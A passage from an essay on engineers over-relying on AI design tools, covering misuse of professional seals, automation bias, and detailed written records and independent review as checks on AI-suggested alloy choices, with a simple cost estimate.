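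There is some evidence that this happens with ordinary engineering documents. In *Engineering Ethics in Texas*, PDH-Pro, which sells training to engineers, reviewed recent disciplinary actions by the state's licensing board and found that improper use of seals was among the most frequent violations. Engineers had sealed documents that they had neither prepared nor directly supervised, sometimes to save time and sometimes under pressure from employers or clients. These cases include only violations the board caught, so they don't show how common the practice is, and they aren't specifically about AI.

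A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Tan, found that over-reliance on automation affects experts as well as novices and that training alone doesn't prevent it. Employers may also encourage quick acceptance. The Aerospace Technology Institute, describing software that plans the machining of parts, says successful adoption depends on users who can "resist the urge to override" output that differs from their own approach. An unfamiliar plan may well be good, but an engineer who hears this advice from her manager has less reason to question the plan.

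Independent review and recorded evidence should make engineers less likely to approve a design without properly checking it. A record that reads "alloy checked, approved" gives a reviewer no evidence to assess. If it reads "320 MPa, supplier's data sheet, tested at 20 °C", a reviewer who knows that the bracket will run at 150 °C can see that the check was inadequate. The engineer also has to open the data sheet to write the more detailed record.

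Such records cost little compared with a bad alloy. Ten minutes of writing costs about €17 at €100 an hour. If the tool is wrong 8% of the time and a bad alloy costs €30,000, the record covers its cost if it raises the share of errors found by 0.7 percentage points. This assumes that engineers write the record while they check, before they know which alloy they have to defend. *AI as Consumer and Participant* describes a persistent problem in safety-critical work, where engineers reconstruct their reasons for a certification review instead of recording them when they decide.

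The reviewer also has to check some things herself instead of relying on the designer's checks. She could look up one property in the original source before reading the designer's conclusion, and ask which requirements the designer gave the tool.

There is little evidence that these measures work for AI-generated designs. Tan's wing-spar analysis shows that criteria fixed in advance can stop a favourable result from passing automatically, but Tan both designed and demonstrated the procedure, and did not compare it with ordinary review. The guidance from NSPE, the North Carolina board and ACEC includes no data on how many AI errors reviewers find, with or without written evidence.
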